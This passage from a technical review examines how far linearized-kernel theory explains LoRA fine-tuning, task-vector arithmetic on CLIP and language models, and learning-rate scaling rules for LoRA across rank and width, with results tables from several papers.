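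Rahimi Afzal and colleagues respond to such failures by adding the penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. They tested it with rank-8 LoRA on RoBERTa-base. Their theory assumes gradient descent and squared error, but the tests used a version of Adam and cross-entropy loss. The table shows some of their results on SST-2 and on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. The gap is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models at a single point in training.

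| Task | Penalty $\lambda$ | Distance from pretrained weights | Gap to linearized model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% |
| CoLA | 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| SST-2 | 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

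The penalty reliably keeps the weights closer to their pretrained values, but its effect on linearity is much less consistent. On SST-2, every penalty tested from 0.1 to 2 left a larger gap than no penalty. The strongest penalty reduced the weights' distance from their pretrained values by 88% but the gap by only 39%. It also lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on SST-2 and 5.1 points on CoLA. Moderate penalties barely lowered accuracy but did little to improve linearity.

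Rahimi Afzal's group then asked whether the kernel can predict the results of fine-tuning before it starts. They used the condition number, the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest after adding 0.0001 to both. In the linearized model, a high condition number means that some parts of the error shrink far more slowly than others. They computed the kernel from 32 training examples. For a large dataset of Yelp reviews, computing it took about 4 minutes, while fine-tuning took nearly 13 hours.

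With LoRA on the first and last layers, the four datasets they tested have the same order by condition number as by loss:

| Dataset | Condition number | Loss on new data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 4,167 | 0.260 | 88.2% |
| IMDb | 5,899 | 0.272 | 89.5% |
| SST-2 | 6,413 | 0.392 | 82.8% |
| CoLA | 9,490 | 0.529 | 73.2% |

The correlation they call perfect is perfect in rank order for the loss, but not for accuracy, since IMDb has higher accuracy than Yelp. There are also only four datasets, and they differ in so many ways that other measures of difficulty might rank them just as well.

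Developers would find it more useful to predict which layers to train on a given dataset. On SST-2, the condition number correctly ranked all four options by accuracy. On Yelp, the option with the highest condition number had the highest accuracy, though the four accuracies were within 0.04 points. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that comparisons are fair only between options with the same kind and number of trainable weights, because they held the small added constant fixed. That rules out many comparisons a developer would want to make.

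### Kernels in models with 8 billion weights

The kernel of a large model can grow during fine-tuning and still keep its shape. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured this in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B while they fine-tuned both with LoRA to judge the sentiment of financial text. They compared the kernel $K_t$ at each stage with the initial kernel $K_0$ by cosine similarity:

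$$\cos(K_0,K_t)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_0(x_i,x_j)\,K_t(x_i,x_j)}{\|K_0\|\,\|K_t\|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two kernels differ only by a constant positive factor. It stayed above 0.99 throughout training, although the size of the kernel changed. Wang and colleagues call this *NTK-like* behavior.

A change in size alone does little damage to the theory. Suppose the kernel at time $t$ is $c(t)K_0$. The outputs on the training examples then obey

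$$\frac{du}{dt}=-2\,c(t)\,K_0\,(u-y)$$

which is the equation for a fixed kernel with a clock that runs at speed $c(t)$. The outputs follow the same path as in the linearized model and end at the same place, only sooner or later. The two-weight network has exactly this property: however much its kernel grows, the cosine similarity remains 1. Yet with a target of 4, post-hoc linearization recovered only 67% of the change. NTK-like behavior can therefore preserve the linearized model's predictions about what a network learns while its predictions about timing and weight changes fail.

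Wang's group also prove a version for kernels that keep their shape only approximately. If the similarity never falls below $1-\epsilon$, training follows the initial kernel on a rescaled clock, plus a disturbance of at most

$$\eta\,\|K_0\|\,\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}\,\|\chi\|$$

where $\chi$ is now the list of output derivatives. At a similarity of 0.99, the fraction is about 0.14. The disturbance is then at most 14% of the fastest change in the outputs that a kernel of that size could cause. This sounds small, but the kernel changes most parts of the output far more slowly than that.

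For example, suppose a kernel has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and fine-tuning raises the second to 10. The cosine similarity between the old and new kernels is 0.996. But the error along the second eigenvector now shrinks ten times as fast as the initial kernel predicts, while the error along the first shrinks at the predicted rate. Rescaling time cannot account for both rates. A high cosine similarity therefore mostly reflects agreement in the few directions in which the model learns fastest.

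A measurement on LLaMA-3-8B has the same weakness. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, propose saving memory by computing gradients through only some of the token positions in each text. Their method relies on a linear approximation, so they checked how far fine-tuning moves the model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the average relative change in the weights stayed below 1.1% in every group of parameters, even when they trained through all positions. They point out that small weight changes can still alter the kernel, so they also measured a kernel.

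Training through 100 positions, they found similarities above 0.95 on BoolQ and between 0.92 and 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Over four epochs (passes through the training data) on ARC-Challenge, nearly all of the change happened in the first. The similarity changed by only 0.0015 on average between the first and fourth epochs, which suggests that the kernel had settled.

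The kernel in this test is an inner product of hidden states, the network's internal vectors at a given layer and position, rather than of gradients. It measures fairly directly whether the model's representations change, but it does not measure the NTK. At each position, the kernels of the tested models are also dominated by a few directions, with the largest eigenvalue accounting for between 19% and 67% of the total. Two such kernels can therefore look very similar even if the smaller directions have changed a great deal. Kowsher and Chen say that the results do not establish exact linearity, and that they use the theory as a guide to design.

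The theory was a good guide to which positions in the text to train through, but a poor guide to how many. In a model that reads from left to right, later positions have access to more of the text, so the theory implies that they should carry the richest training signal. Under its idealized conditions, the last position alone can produce every change in the training outputs that all positions together can. In practice, training through the last 10 positions raised LLaMA-3-8B's score on ARC-Challenge from 44.5% to 66.2%. Training through the last 100 raised it to 76.4%, better than the 72.8% from all positions. Kowsher and Chen explain that one position is too few because the theory describes what training could eventually reach, not how quickly it gets there.

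### Predicting how much data a task needs

The kernel also yields a prediction that does not require watching the kernel during training. Sun and Raskutti try to explain why a few epochs of fine-tuning are usually enough. In their theory, a good pretrained model starts near the target and so needs little training, while the error from changes in the kernel builds up the longer training continues. Both favor stopping early. How fast the remaining error falls with more data depends on the kernel's eigenvalues. If the $k$-th largest eigenvalue shrinks as $k^{-2\beta}$, the expected squared error after training on $N$ examples shrinks as

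$$N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$$

A task with a larger $\beta$ should therefore need fewer examples. Sun and Raskutti estimated $\beta$ for six tasks from 100 examples each, using GPT-Neo-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. The estimates were 0.60, 0.58 and 0.54 for three tasks that involve judging how closely two sentences are related. For three classification tasks, the estimates were 0.62 (Amazon reviews), 0.55 (MRPC) and 0.51 (RTE). Fine-tuning performance followed the predicted order in both groups.

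The chance of getting both orders right by luck is 1 in 36, so this is real but modest support. The sizes of the effects fit the formula less well. It gives exponents of 0.55 for Amazon reviews and 0.50 for RTE, so ten times as much data should cut the error by factors of about 3.6 and 3.2 respectively. But the model came close to its best accuracy on Amazon reviews with fewer than 500 examples, while its accuracy on RTE improved slowly and remained the worst of the three. Such a small difference in exponents can hardly explain this, so other differences between the tasks probably matter more.

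The experiment does not show that fine-tuning was linear, either. Sun and Raskutti's proof requires weights that stayed close to their random starting values during pretraining, so it probably doesn't cover GPT-Neo. Their classification experiments also attach a new output layer to GPT-Neo, the setup in which the kernel did worst on RoBERTa. The kernel's initial eigenvalues may still be informative about a task after the kernel changes.

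### How far current post-training meets the conditions

Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant, has some features that favor linearity. Instruction tuning trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, so it needs no new output layer. The steps can also be small. Kowsher and Chen used a learning rate of 0.00002 for full fine-tuning of LLaMA-3-8B, within the range that Malladi and colleagues tried with Adam on RoBERTa.

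The amount of data is much less favorable to the linear regime. An SST-2 run with 16 examples per class uses 32 examples, while Wang's group select their data from a public instruction collection of 1.8 million. Even small steps add up over long training runs. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 0.00002, 500 steps can therefore move a weight by about 0.01, and 50,000 steps can move it by about 1. Actual changes should be much smaller because many steps cancel out.

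The model's familiarity with the task varies more. A model that has read many questions and answers may need only a small update to answer in a consistent format. A model learning a skill it lacks starts with large errors on many examples, so the argument from natural tasks no longer applies.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own outputs and is rewarded for good ones, so the training examples change as the model changes. The closed-form solution of kernel regression, however, assumes fixed examples and targets. The measurements on RoBERTa, LLaMA-3 and Qwen3 all come from supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed in advance, so a stable kernel there is not good evidence that the kernel would be stable under reinforcement learning.

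Developers also choose learning rates for performance, not for linearity. If the explanation for AG News is right, their runs may leave the linear regime even on tasks that a linear model could solve almost as well. Post-hoc linearization can check whether a particular run has done so with fairly little compute. It requires only the derivative of the outputs along the direction in which the weights moved, not the full kernel, and computing this derivative for an input takes only a few times as much compute as running the model once.

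## Adding and subtracting fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning on a task $t$ moves a model's weights from their pretrained values $\theta_0$ to new values $\theta_t$. Researchers call the difference, $\tau_t=\theta_t-\theta_0$, a *task vector*. Adding the vectors of several tasks to the pretrained weights often gives a single model that does fairly well on all of them, and subtracting a vector often removes an ability while leaving most others intact. This technique, called *task arithmetic*, requires no further training, and the linearized model gives a simple explanation of why it should work.

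### The explanation from linearity

If a model's outputs are linear in its weights, then for any input $x$

$$\bar f(x;\theta_0+\tau_1+\tau_2)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\tau_1+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\tau_2$$

In the linear regime, adding two changes to the weights also adds the changes they make to the output. Wortsman and colleagues suggested in 2022 that arithmetic on fine-tuned weights works because fine-tuning stays in this regime.

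Even when the model is linear, the combined model matches the first fine-tuned model on task 1 only if the last term is close to zero on inputs from task 1. An example is the linear model $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. Task 1 is to output 1 on the input (1, 0), and task 2 is to output 1 on the input (1, 1). Gradient descent gives the task vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Adding them gives a model with weights (1.5, 0.5), which fails both tasks because it outputs 1.5 on the first input and 2 on the second.

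Under SGD, the kernel determines when such interference occurs. The last term is zero if the kernel between inputs from the two tasks is zero. In the example above, the kernel between the two inputs is 1.

### The test on CLIP

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the explanation on CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. They fine-tuned three versions of its image network on eight classification tasks, including car models, textures, satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and then applied post-hoc linearization. This substantially lowered single-task accuracy for all three versions. For the smallest, ViT-B/32, the published averages imply a fall from over 90% to roughly 70%.

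This did not settle the question, because the nonlinear part of the change might help on single tasks but play no role when vectors are combined. They therefore added all eight vectors and applied the sum to both the ordinary network and its linearized version. In each case they multiplied the sum by whichever factor between 0 and 1 worked best on held-out data. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight tasks. The figures in brackets are normalized accuracies, which give the combined model's accuracy as a percentage of what the same kind of model achieves with each task's vector alone.

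| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 (76.5) | 75.5 (80.0) | 85.1 (88.8) |
| Post-hoc linearization | 57.1 (81.9) | 65.0 (85.2) | 75.2 (90.0) |
| Training inside the linearized model | 76.5 (85.4) | 81.3 (86.0) | 88.5 (93.5) |

In ViT-B/32, adding the vectors raises accuracy by 23 points in the ordinary network but by less than 9 in the linearized one. Wortsman's group had proposed the linear explanation before this test, and its prediction turned out to be wrong. It failed because it assumes that the gradients of the outputs stay fixed during fine-tuning.

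Linearity does seem to reduce interference, though. Normalized accuracies are higher after post-hoc linearization, so the linearized model loses less when the vectors are combined. It ends up less accurate only because it started out much less accurate on each task.

The subtraction results support this reading, since a model meant to forget a task does not need to be good at it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted as much of each task's vector as they could while keeping 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. In ViT-B/32, accuracy on the unwanted task fell from 48.4% to 24.0% in the ordinary network and to 14.8% after post-hoc linearization.

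### A better method from a failed explanation

Linearized models have less interference but start from worse single-task accuracy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by training the models in linearized form from the start, so that the task vectors suited the model that would use them. The combined model reached 76.5% in ViT-B/32 and 88.5% in ViT-L/14, better than with ordinary fine-tuning. Subtraction also removed more of the target task, lowering accuracy on it to 10.9% and 7.9%. The linear theory described ordinary fine-tuning inaccurately, but it was still a good guide to designing a different kind. Linearized training takes two to three times as much computation per input and about twice the memory.

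Linearized training did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model that needs a new output layer for each task, as the experiments on RoBERTa would lead us to expect. The model was a ViT-B/16 pretrained only on labeled ImageNet pictures, unlike CLIP, which needs no new layer because it classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Linearized training still reduced interference, but its single-task accuracy was so much lower that the combined model reached only 41.8%, against 54.9% for ordinary fine-tuning.

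The gap between the ordinary and linearized models narrows with model size. The loss from post-hoc linearization is 14.3 points in ViT-B/32, 10.5 in ViT-B/16 and 9.9 in ViT-L/14. The advantage of training inside the linearized model changes less regularly, from 5.1 to 5.8 to 3.4 points. When other groups repeated the comparison, this advantage shrank steadily with model size. It fell from 6.3 to 4.3 to 1.1 points in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (Jin, Hou and colleagues, 2024) and from 4.4 to 3.6 to 2.1 in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026).

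Ortiz-Jimenez's group suggest that each weight in a larger model has to change less to fit the training examples, which keeps the model closer to linear. Very wide networks are linear for the same reason, but the data only weakly support this explanation for these models. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same number of weights, about 86 million, and differ in whether they cut an image into patches 32 or 16 pixels wide. Yet the gap narrows by 3.8 of the total 4.4 points between these two, and by only 0.6 between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, which has about 300 million weights. Three models are also too few to extrapolate to language models a thousand times as large.

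### Weight disentanglement

In place of linearity, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose *weight disentanglement*. Suppose that each task $t$ has its own set of inputs $D_t$, with no overlap between tasks. A model is disentangled if, for every choice of scaling factors $\alpha_t$ in some range,

$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_s\alpha_s\tau_s\Big)=\begin{cases}f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } D_t\\ f(x;\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ is in none of the sets}\end{cases}$$

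In words, each task vector changes the outputs on its own task and nowhere else.

Adding task vectors can work even when the network is not linear in its weights. For example, two copies of the two-weight network side by side compute $f=abx_1+cdx_2$, with all four weights starting at 1. Task 1 is to output 4 on the input (1, 0), and task 2 is to output 4 on (0, 1). The first task vector raises only $a$ and $b$ to 2, and the second raises only $c$ and $d$ to 2. Adding both vectors gives the correct output on both tasks, whereas post-hoc linearization would give 3 on each. CLIP also shows a strong nonlinear effect within each task, but its tasks interfere moderately with each other.

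Disentanglement explains almost nothing about why task arithmetic works, because the equation above is just what successful task arithmetic means. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the equivalence trivial. Disentanglement therefore can't be used to predict which models or tasks will allow task arithmetic. It is more useful as a measurement. For two tasks, one can count how often the model with both task vectors makes a different prediction from the model with only the relevant one. In CLIP, this error is small near the pretrained weights and grows once the scaling factors exceed 1.

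A ViT-B/32 trained from random weights, without pretraining, averaged 48.5% on single tasks, but adding its eight task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. Pretraining therefore seems to make task arithmetic possible. Training the linearized model from random weights did not help either, since it averaged 27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% after addition. The linearized model's outputs do add up exactly, so linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for task arithmetic.

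Ortiz-Jimenez's group prove that the linearized model can do task arithmetic if the eigenfunctions it uses for each task (the kernel's eigenvectors, extended to all inputs) are zero on the other tasks' inputs. They tested this in CLIP on pairs of tasks, such as satellite images and cars. The eigenfunctions were much stronger on the task used for training than on the other task. The separation was considerably poorer in a randomly initialized network. These results support the theory because they could have contradicted it, but they confirm only the direction of the predicted effect and apply only to the linearized model.

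### Where disentanglement might come from

Favero (2025) wrote in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a thesis that includes the CLIP experiments, that it was not yet known how disentanglement emerges during pretraining. Several groups have since offered partial answers.

The simplest theoretical account covers only addition. If gradient descent treats a whole dataset as a single batch, one pass is a single step, so the task vector is $-\eta\nabla L_t(\theta_0)$. The sum of several such vectors is exactly the update from one step of training on all the tasks together. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) proves this and bounds the error that builds up over later passes in feed-forward networks. On vision tasks, merging models after one pass worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. *Model Merging* (2026) restates the result as a foundation for task arithmetic.

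The identity holds for any network, even one with random starting weights, where task arithmetic fails. The identity alone therefore cannot explain why task arithmetic works, and pretraining must contribute something else. The identity also depends on plain gradient descent, because separate SignGD steps do not add up to a joint step.

Liu and colleagues propose that disentanglement comes from a property of the pretrained model they call *task-feature specialization*, which means that different tasks rely on different internal features. They identify these features with the columns of the weight matrices. Training on one task then changes only columns that do not affect the other task's outputs, as in the pair of two-weight networks above. Liu and colleagues prove that specialization is sufficient for disentanglement and that it makes the columns used by different tasks perpendicular.

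The proof relies on the linear approximation that had already failed for ordinary CLIP models, and Liu's group concede that complete specialization rarely occurs in practice. Their evidence from the pretrained weights is also weak. In a CLIP ViT-B/16, the angles between weight columns cluster sharply around 90 degrees. Two random vectors with 768 entries are also typically within about 2 degrees of perpendicular, yet random networks cannot do task arithmetic.

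Liu and colleagues' intervention is better evidence that geometry matters. They added a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight change toward being perpendicular to each other and having length 1. This raised the accuracy of ordinary task addition from 70.3% to 73.4% in ViT-B/32 and from 84.1% to 88.2% in ViT-L/14. Normalized accuracy in ViT-L/14 rose to 100.1%, which they interpret as almost no interference. However, dividing accuracy by normalized accuracy suggests that the single-task models' accuracy fell from about 94% to 88%, so part of the improvement in normalized accuracy comes from comparing against weaker models.

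Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, use the linearized model more directly. In that model, adding $\alpha\tau_2$ changes the outputs on task 1 by an average squared amount of

$$\alpha^2\,\tau_2^\top G_1\,\tau_2,\qquad G_1=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\text{ in task 1}}\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\,\nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top$$

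One can compute $G_1$ once, share it in place of the data, and use it to penalize this quantity while training on task 2. The full matrix would have trillions of entries even for a small network, so the paper approximates each layer's part of it with two small matrices. Computing these approximations for all eight vision tasks takes about 4 minutes.

In ViT-B/32, the penalty raised the combined accuracy of linearized training from 78.8% to 86.0%, close to the 90.9% that separate models average. It also nearly eliminated the need to scale the vectors down. Without scaling, ordinary task vectors gave 32.0%, worse than the pretrained model, while the penalized ones gave 85.8%. The formula for interference is exact in a linearized model, so these results do not show that ordinary fine-tuning is linear. But the penalty also raised accuracy from 78.2% to 83.1% in an ordinary network with only the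 attention layers trainable.

### From images to language

The evidence from language models is thinner and less consistent. Most of the controlled comparisons use versions of T5-base, which has about 220 million weights. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found a region of low interference around its pretrained weights for one pair of tasks, judging film reviews and answering science questions. Two other groups measured the accuracy of combined models:

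| Training method | Porrello and colleagues: T5-base, six tasks | Jin and colleagues: Flan-T5-base, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 73.2 |
| Inside the linearized model | 76.9 | 77.8 |
| Attention layers only | 72.9 | 85.3 |

Linearized training helps in both experiments, but by only 1.2 points in the first. Training only the attention layers gave the best result in Jin and colleagues' language experiment and the worst in the other. They had proposed this method because, on CLIP, attention layers trained alone stayed closer to linear than the whole network did. One possible reason for the difference is that Flan-T5 is a version of T5 already instruction-tuned on a collection that includes the test tasks, so it had little left to learn.

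Disentanglement does not explain how addition works in larger models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged different numbers of fine-tuned models and compared each merged model's average benchmark score with the base model's. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, task arithmetic beat the base model in 20% of combinations of two, 80% of combinations of four, and every combination of six or more. If each vector affected only its own task, useful vectors should also help in pairs, and if the vectors interfered with each other, adding more should lower the scores. Perhaps the flaws of individual fine-tuned models partly cancel out when enough are combined. TIES-Merging, a more elaborate method that builds on task arithmetic, produced smaller gains.

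Subtraction has a clearer problem, since it can harm unrelated abilities. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports an attempt to make Llama-2-7B less toxic by fine-tuning it on toxic text and subtracting the resulting vector. This could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge, because the vector shared components with vectors for unrelated material such as physics books. Subtraction worked much better after the researchers removed the shared components.

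The definition of disentanglement assumes that each task has its own inputs, such as traffic signs for one task and satellite images for another. Language may be harder because a behavior like toxicity can appear in responses to almost any input. A vector that changed the outputs only on a separate set of inputs could not remove it.

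## Learning-rate rules for LoRA from very wide networks

LoRA trains the product of two thin matrices, and the best learning rate can change with the rank, the matrices' starting values or the fixed factor that scales the product. Theorists have tried to derive the best rate by letting the network's width and the LoRA rank grow without limit. Unlike the linearized model, this simplification allows features to change during training. Experiments have mostly confirmed its rules for rank, but not its rules for width.

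### The size of one step

Consider a layer with an $n$ by $n$ weight matrix $W$. It takes a list $z$ of $n$ inputs, each around 1 in size, and outputs $Wz$. Let $g$ list the rates at which the loss rises with each output. The gradient for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is $g_i z_j$, so one step of SignGD changes output $i$ by

$$-\eta\,\text{sign}(g_i)\sum_{j=1}^n |z_j|$$

The terms in the sum are all positive, so the change is about $\eta n$ in size. As the width grows, the change grows without bound if the learning rate stays fixed, and shrinks to zero if the rate falls faster than $1/n$. Full fine-tuning therefore needs a rate proportional to $1/n$.

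Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, apply the same reasoning to LoRA. The adapter adds $\tilde\alpha BAz$ to the layer's output, and one step changes this by

$$\tilde\alpha B\,\Delta A\,z \;+\; \tilde\alpha\,\Delta B\,A z \;+\; \tilde\alpha\,\Delta B\,\Delta A\,z$$

The first term comes from training $A$ alone, the second from training $B$ alone, and the third from the two changes together. Chen and colleagues look for the learning rate that keeps the size of their sum constant as $n$ and $r$ grow. They assume SignGD in place of Adam, a single trainable LoRA layer, a loss computed on one training example, and a number of steps that doesn't depend on $n$ or $r$.

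Suppose that $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero, as is standard. The random entries have variance $1/n$, so each of the $r$ entries of $Az$ starts at around 1. Once $B$ is no longer zero, each step on $A$ moves these entries by about $\eta n$, for the same reason as in full fine-tuning. The second term adds up $r$ such entries, each multiplied by $\tilde\alpha\eta$, so its size is the larger of

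$$\tilde\alpha\,\eta\, r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde\alpha\,\eta^2\, r\, n$$

With a constant multiplier, the second expression limits the learning rate, and setting it to 1 gives $\eta = n^{-1/2}r^{-1/2}$. Quadrupling the rank should therefore halve the learning rate. With the multiplier $\tilde\alpha=1/r$, the rank cancels out.

If $B$ starts random and $A$ starts at zero, a training step changes the entries of $Az$ by $\eta n$, and multiplying by $B$ keeps the change at about that size. The learning-rate rule is therefore the same as for full fine-tuning.

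| Random matrix | Multiplier $\tilde\alpha$ | Learning rate scales as | Effect of four times the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | constant | $n^{-1/2}r^{-1/2}$ | rate halves |
| $A$ | $1/r$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | none |
| $B$ | constant | $n^{-1}$ | none |
| $B$ | $1/r$ | $r/n$ up to $r=\sqrt n$, then $n^{-1/2}$ | up to four times the rate |
| Full fine-tuning | none | $n^{-1}$ | does not apply |

The third row suggests that one could find the best learning rate with LoRA, which takes less compute, and reuse it for full fine-tuning. The theory doesn't guarantee that this works, because two rates can scale identically and still differ by a constant factor, as $1/n$ and $5/n$ do. Chen's group call matching scaling only a necessary condition for reusing the rate.

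They also conclude that, with a random $A$, training works almost entirely through $B$ when the rank is large, because the first and third terms shrink as $1/\sqrt r$. This looks wrong because their proof treats the entries of $B$ as independent random numbers, but after one step on a single example, the sign of each column of $B$ matches the corresponding entry of $Az$. If the loss still pushes the outputs the same way, the next step moves $A$ in the direction that $B$ amplifies, and the $r$ contributions add up to $r$ instead of partly cancelling to $\sqrt r$. All three terms then have the same size. The learning-rate rule still holds, since the second term already had this size.

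### Tests across ranks

Chen and colleagues tested the first three rows on seven models, including Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an image classifier and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They trained with a version of Adam, used ordinary batches and applied LoRA to many layers at once, so the tests violated most of the theory's assumptions. For each rank, they tried learning rates a factor of two apart. They checked the rules' predicted trends rather than exact exponents. A rate predicted not to depend on rank had to stay within a factor of two, and one predicted to fall with rank had to fall steadily.

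With a random $A$ and a constant multiplier, the best learning rate fell as the rank rose from 4 to 1,024. On most models, it fell by about half each time the rank quadrupled. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose best rate was the same at ranks 16 and 64. Chen's group attributes this to the coarse grid of learning rates, since the loss was nearly flat around the best one. With the multiplier $1/r$, the best rates typically stayed within a factor of two across ranks, although they were slightly lower at the smallest ranks.

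With a random $B$, nearly the same learning rate was best for every rank from 16 to 256, and in most models for full fine-tuning as well. The exception was RoBERTa-large, where full fine-tuning worked best at a slightly lower rate. Chen and colleagues suspect that the new output layer they trained alongside LoRA caused this difference. But their image classifier also had a new output layer, trained at the same fixed rate, and they report no such difference for it.

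An independent experiment supports the first rule quantitatively. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports that, with a constant multiplier of 2, the best learning rate for Adam fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512 on a set of math problems, and to 0.0001 on a set of programming problems. The rate fell by factors of 14 and 10, while the rule gives $\sqrt{256}=16$ for this 256-fold increase in rank. The best rate at rank 2 was the highest tested, so the true factors may be somewhat larger.

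The rules are not equally strong as predictions. Other researchers had already published an empirical rule for carrying learning rates across ranks, and the rank-independence under $1/r$ was also known, so the theory explained both after the fact. The match between full fine-tuning and LoRA with a random $B$ seems to be new, and Chen and colleagues derived it as a conjecture before testing it. This match is also useful because full fine-tuning took more than twice the memory of LoRA at rank 256 in their reinforcement-learning runs on Llama-3.1-8B.

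The fourth row remains untested in this work, and so do the exponents for width, since each sweep varies the rank within one model.

### The factor of ten

The standard LoRA setup initializes $A$ randomly and uses the multiplier $\tilde\alpha=\alpha/r$, with $\alpha$ a constant such as 32. For this setup, the theory gives a learning rate proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ for LoRA and $n^{-1}$ for full fine-tuning, where $n$ is the model's width. The ratio of the LoRA rate to the full fine-tuning rate should therefore grow with the square root of the width, doubling when the width increases from 2,048 to 8,192 units.

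John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines had measured this ratio five months earlier in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. The best LoRA rate was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and it changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. The learning curves for different ranks were so close at the start of training that the team worried about a bug.

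They explain the rank-independence by writing the adapter as $\alpha$ times the average of $r$ products, each formed from one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. All $r$ products have the same expected change in the first step, so the expected change in their average does not depend on $r$.

The factor of 10 had no explanation. Thinking Machines tried to derive it by assuming that LoRA at full rank is equivalent to full fine-tuning. This gives a ratio of $n/(2\alpha)$, which is 32 for a width of 2,048 and 128 for a width of 8,192 when $\alpha=32$. An apparently early version of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide for users of the company's fine-tuning service, gives these factors for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-70B, which have those widths. But a fit to measurements from 14 models contradicted the formula, giving a ratio of 9.8 with no additional dependence on width. The other version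 of the *LoRA Primer* recommends a factor of 10 for every model.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, remeasured the best learning rates on nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The best LoRA rate was 0.001 for every model, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, which was near 0.00003. They and Thinking Machines both fitted the best rate as a power of the width. The table gives the exponents, with those for Thinking Machines taken from its *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*. With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling the width halves the best rate.

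| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Wide-network theory | 0.5 | 1 |
| Thinking Machines, Qwen | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Thinking Machines, Llama | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, Qwen3 | near 0 | 0.27 (0 to 0.75) |
| O'Neill and colleagues, Llama | near 0 | 0 (0 to 0.97) |

No row of measurements matches the theory. A theory in which only width matters also cannot explain why Qwen and Llama differ as much as they do in Thinking Machines' fit. But the measurements are rough, and the two groups disagree about LoRA on Llama. The data from O'Neill's group do not rule out a ratio that grows with the square root of width, because such a ratio would rise only 1.6-fold between widths of 2,048 and 5,120, while neighboring learning rates in their search differ about threefold. Thinking Machines' fit is stronger evidence against growth.

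It is less clear which assumption fails. Larger models are deeper as well as wider, but the theory covers one trainable layer. The number of steps may matter too. While $B$ is close to zero, changes to $A$ have almost no effect, so LoRA's effective learning rate rises during training. Thinking Machines have preliminary evidence that runs of under about 100 steps do best with a learning rate 15 times that of full fine-tuning, rather than 10 times.

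Tarushii Goel, in *LoRA Training Dynamics* (2025), offers a partial explanation for why width drops out. A random row of $A$ in a wide network is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the loss falls fastest, which suggests that LoRA needs a rate that grows with width. But the row does not stay random. Let $G$ be the gradient for the full weight matrix. If $G$ stays fixed and rank-1 LoRA trains with SGD, $B$ soon points along $-Ga$, where $a$ is the row of $A$, and each further step changes the row to roughly

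$$a + \eta\, G^\top G\, a$$

Repeating this step turns $a$ toward the strongest direction of $G$ at any width. The alignment rose sharply within a few steps in Llama-3.2-1B. Goel also initialized $A$ in that direction. The best learning rate for LoRA then matched the best rate for full fine-tuning in 100-step runs on Llama-3.2-3B. The argument uses SGD and does not yield the number 10.

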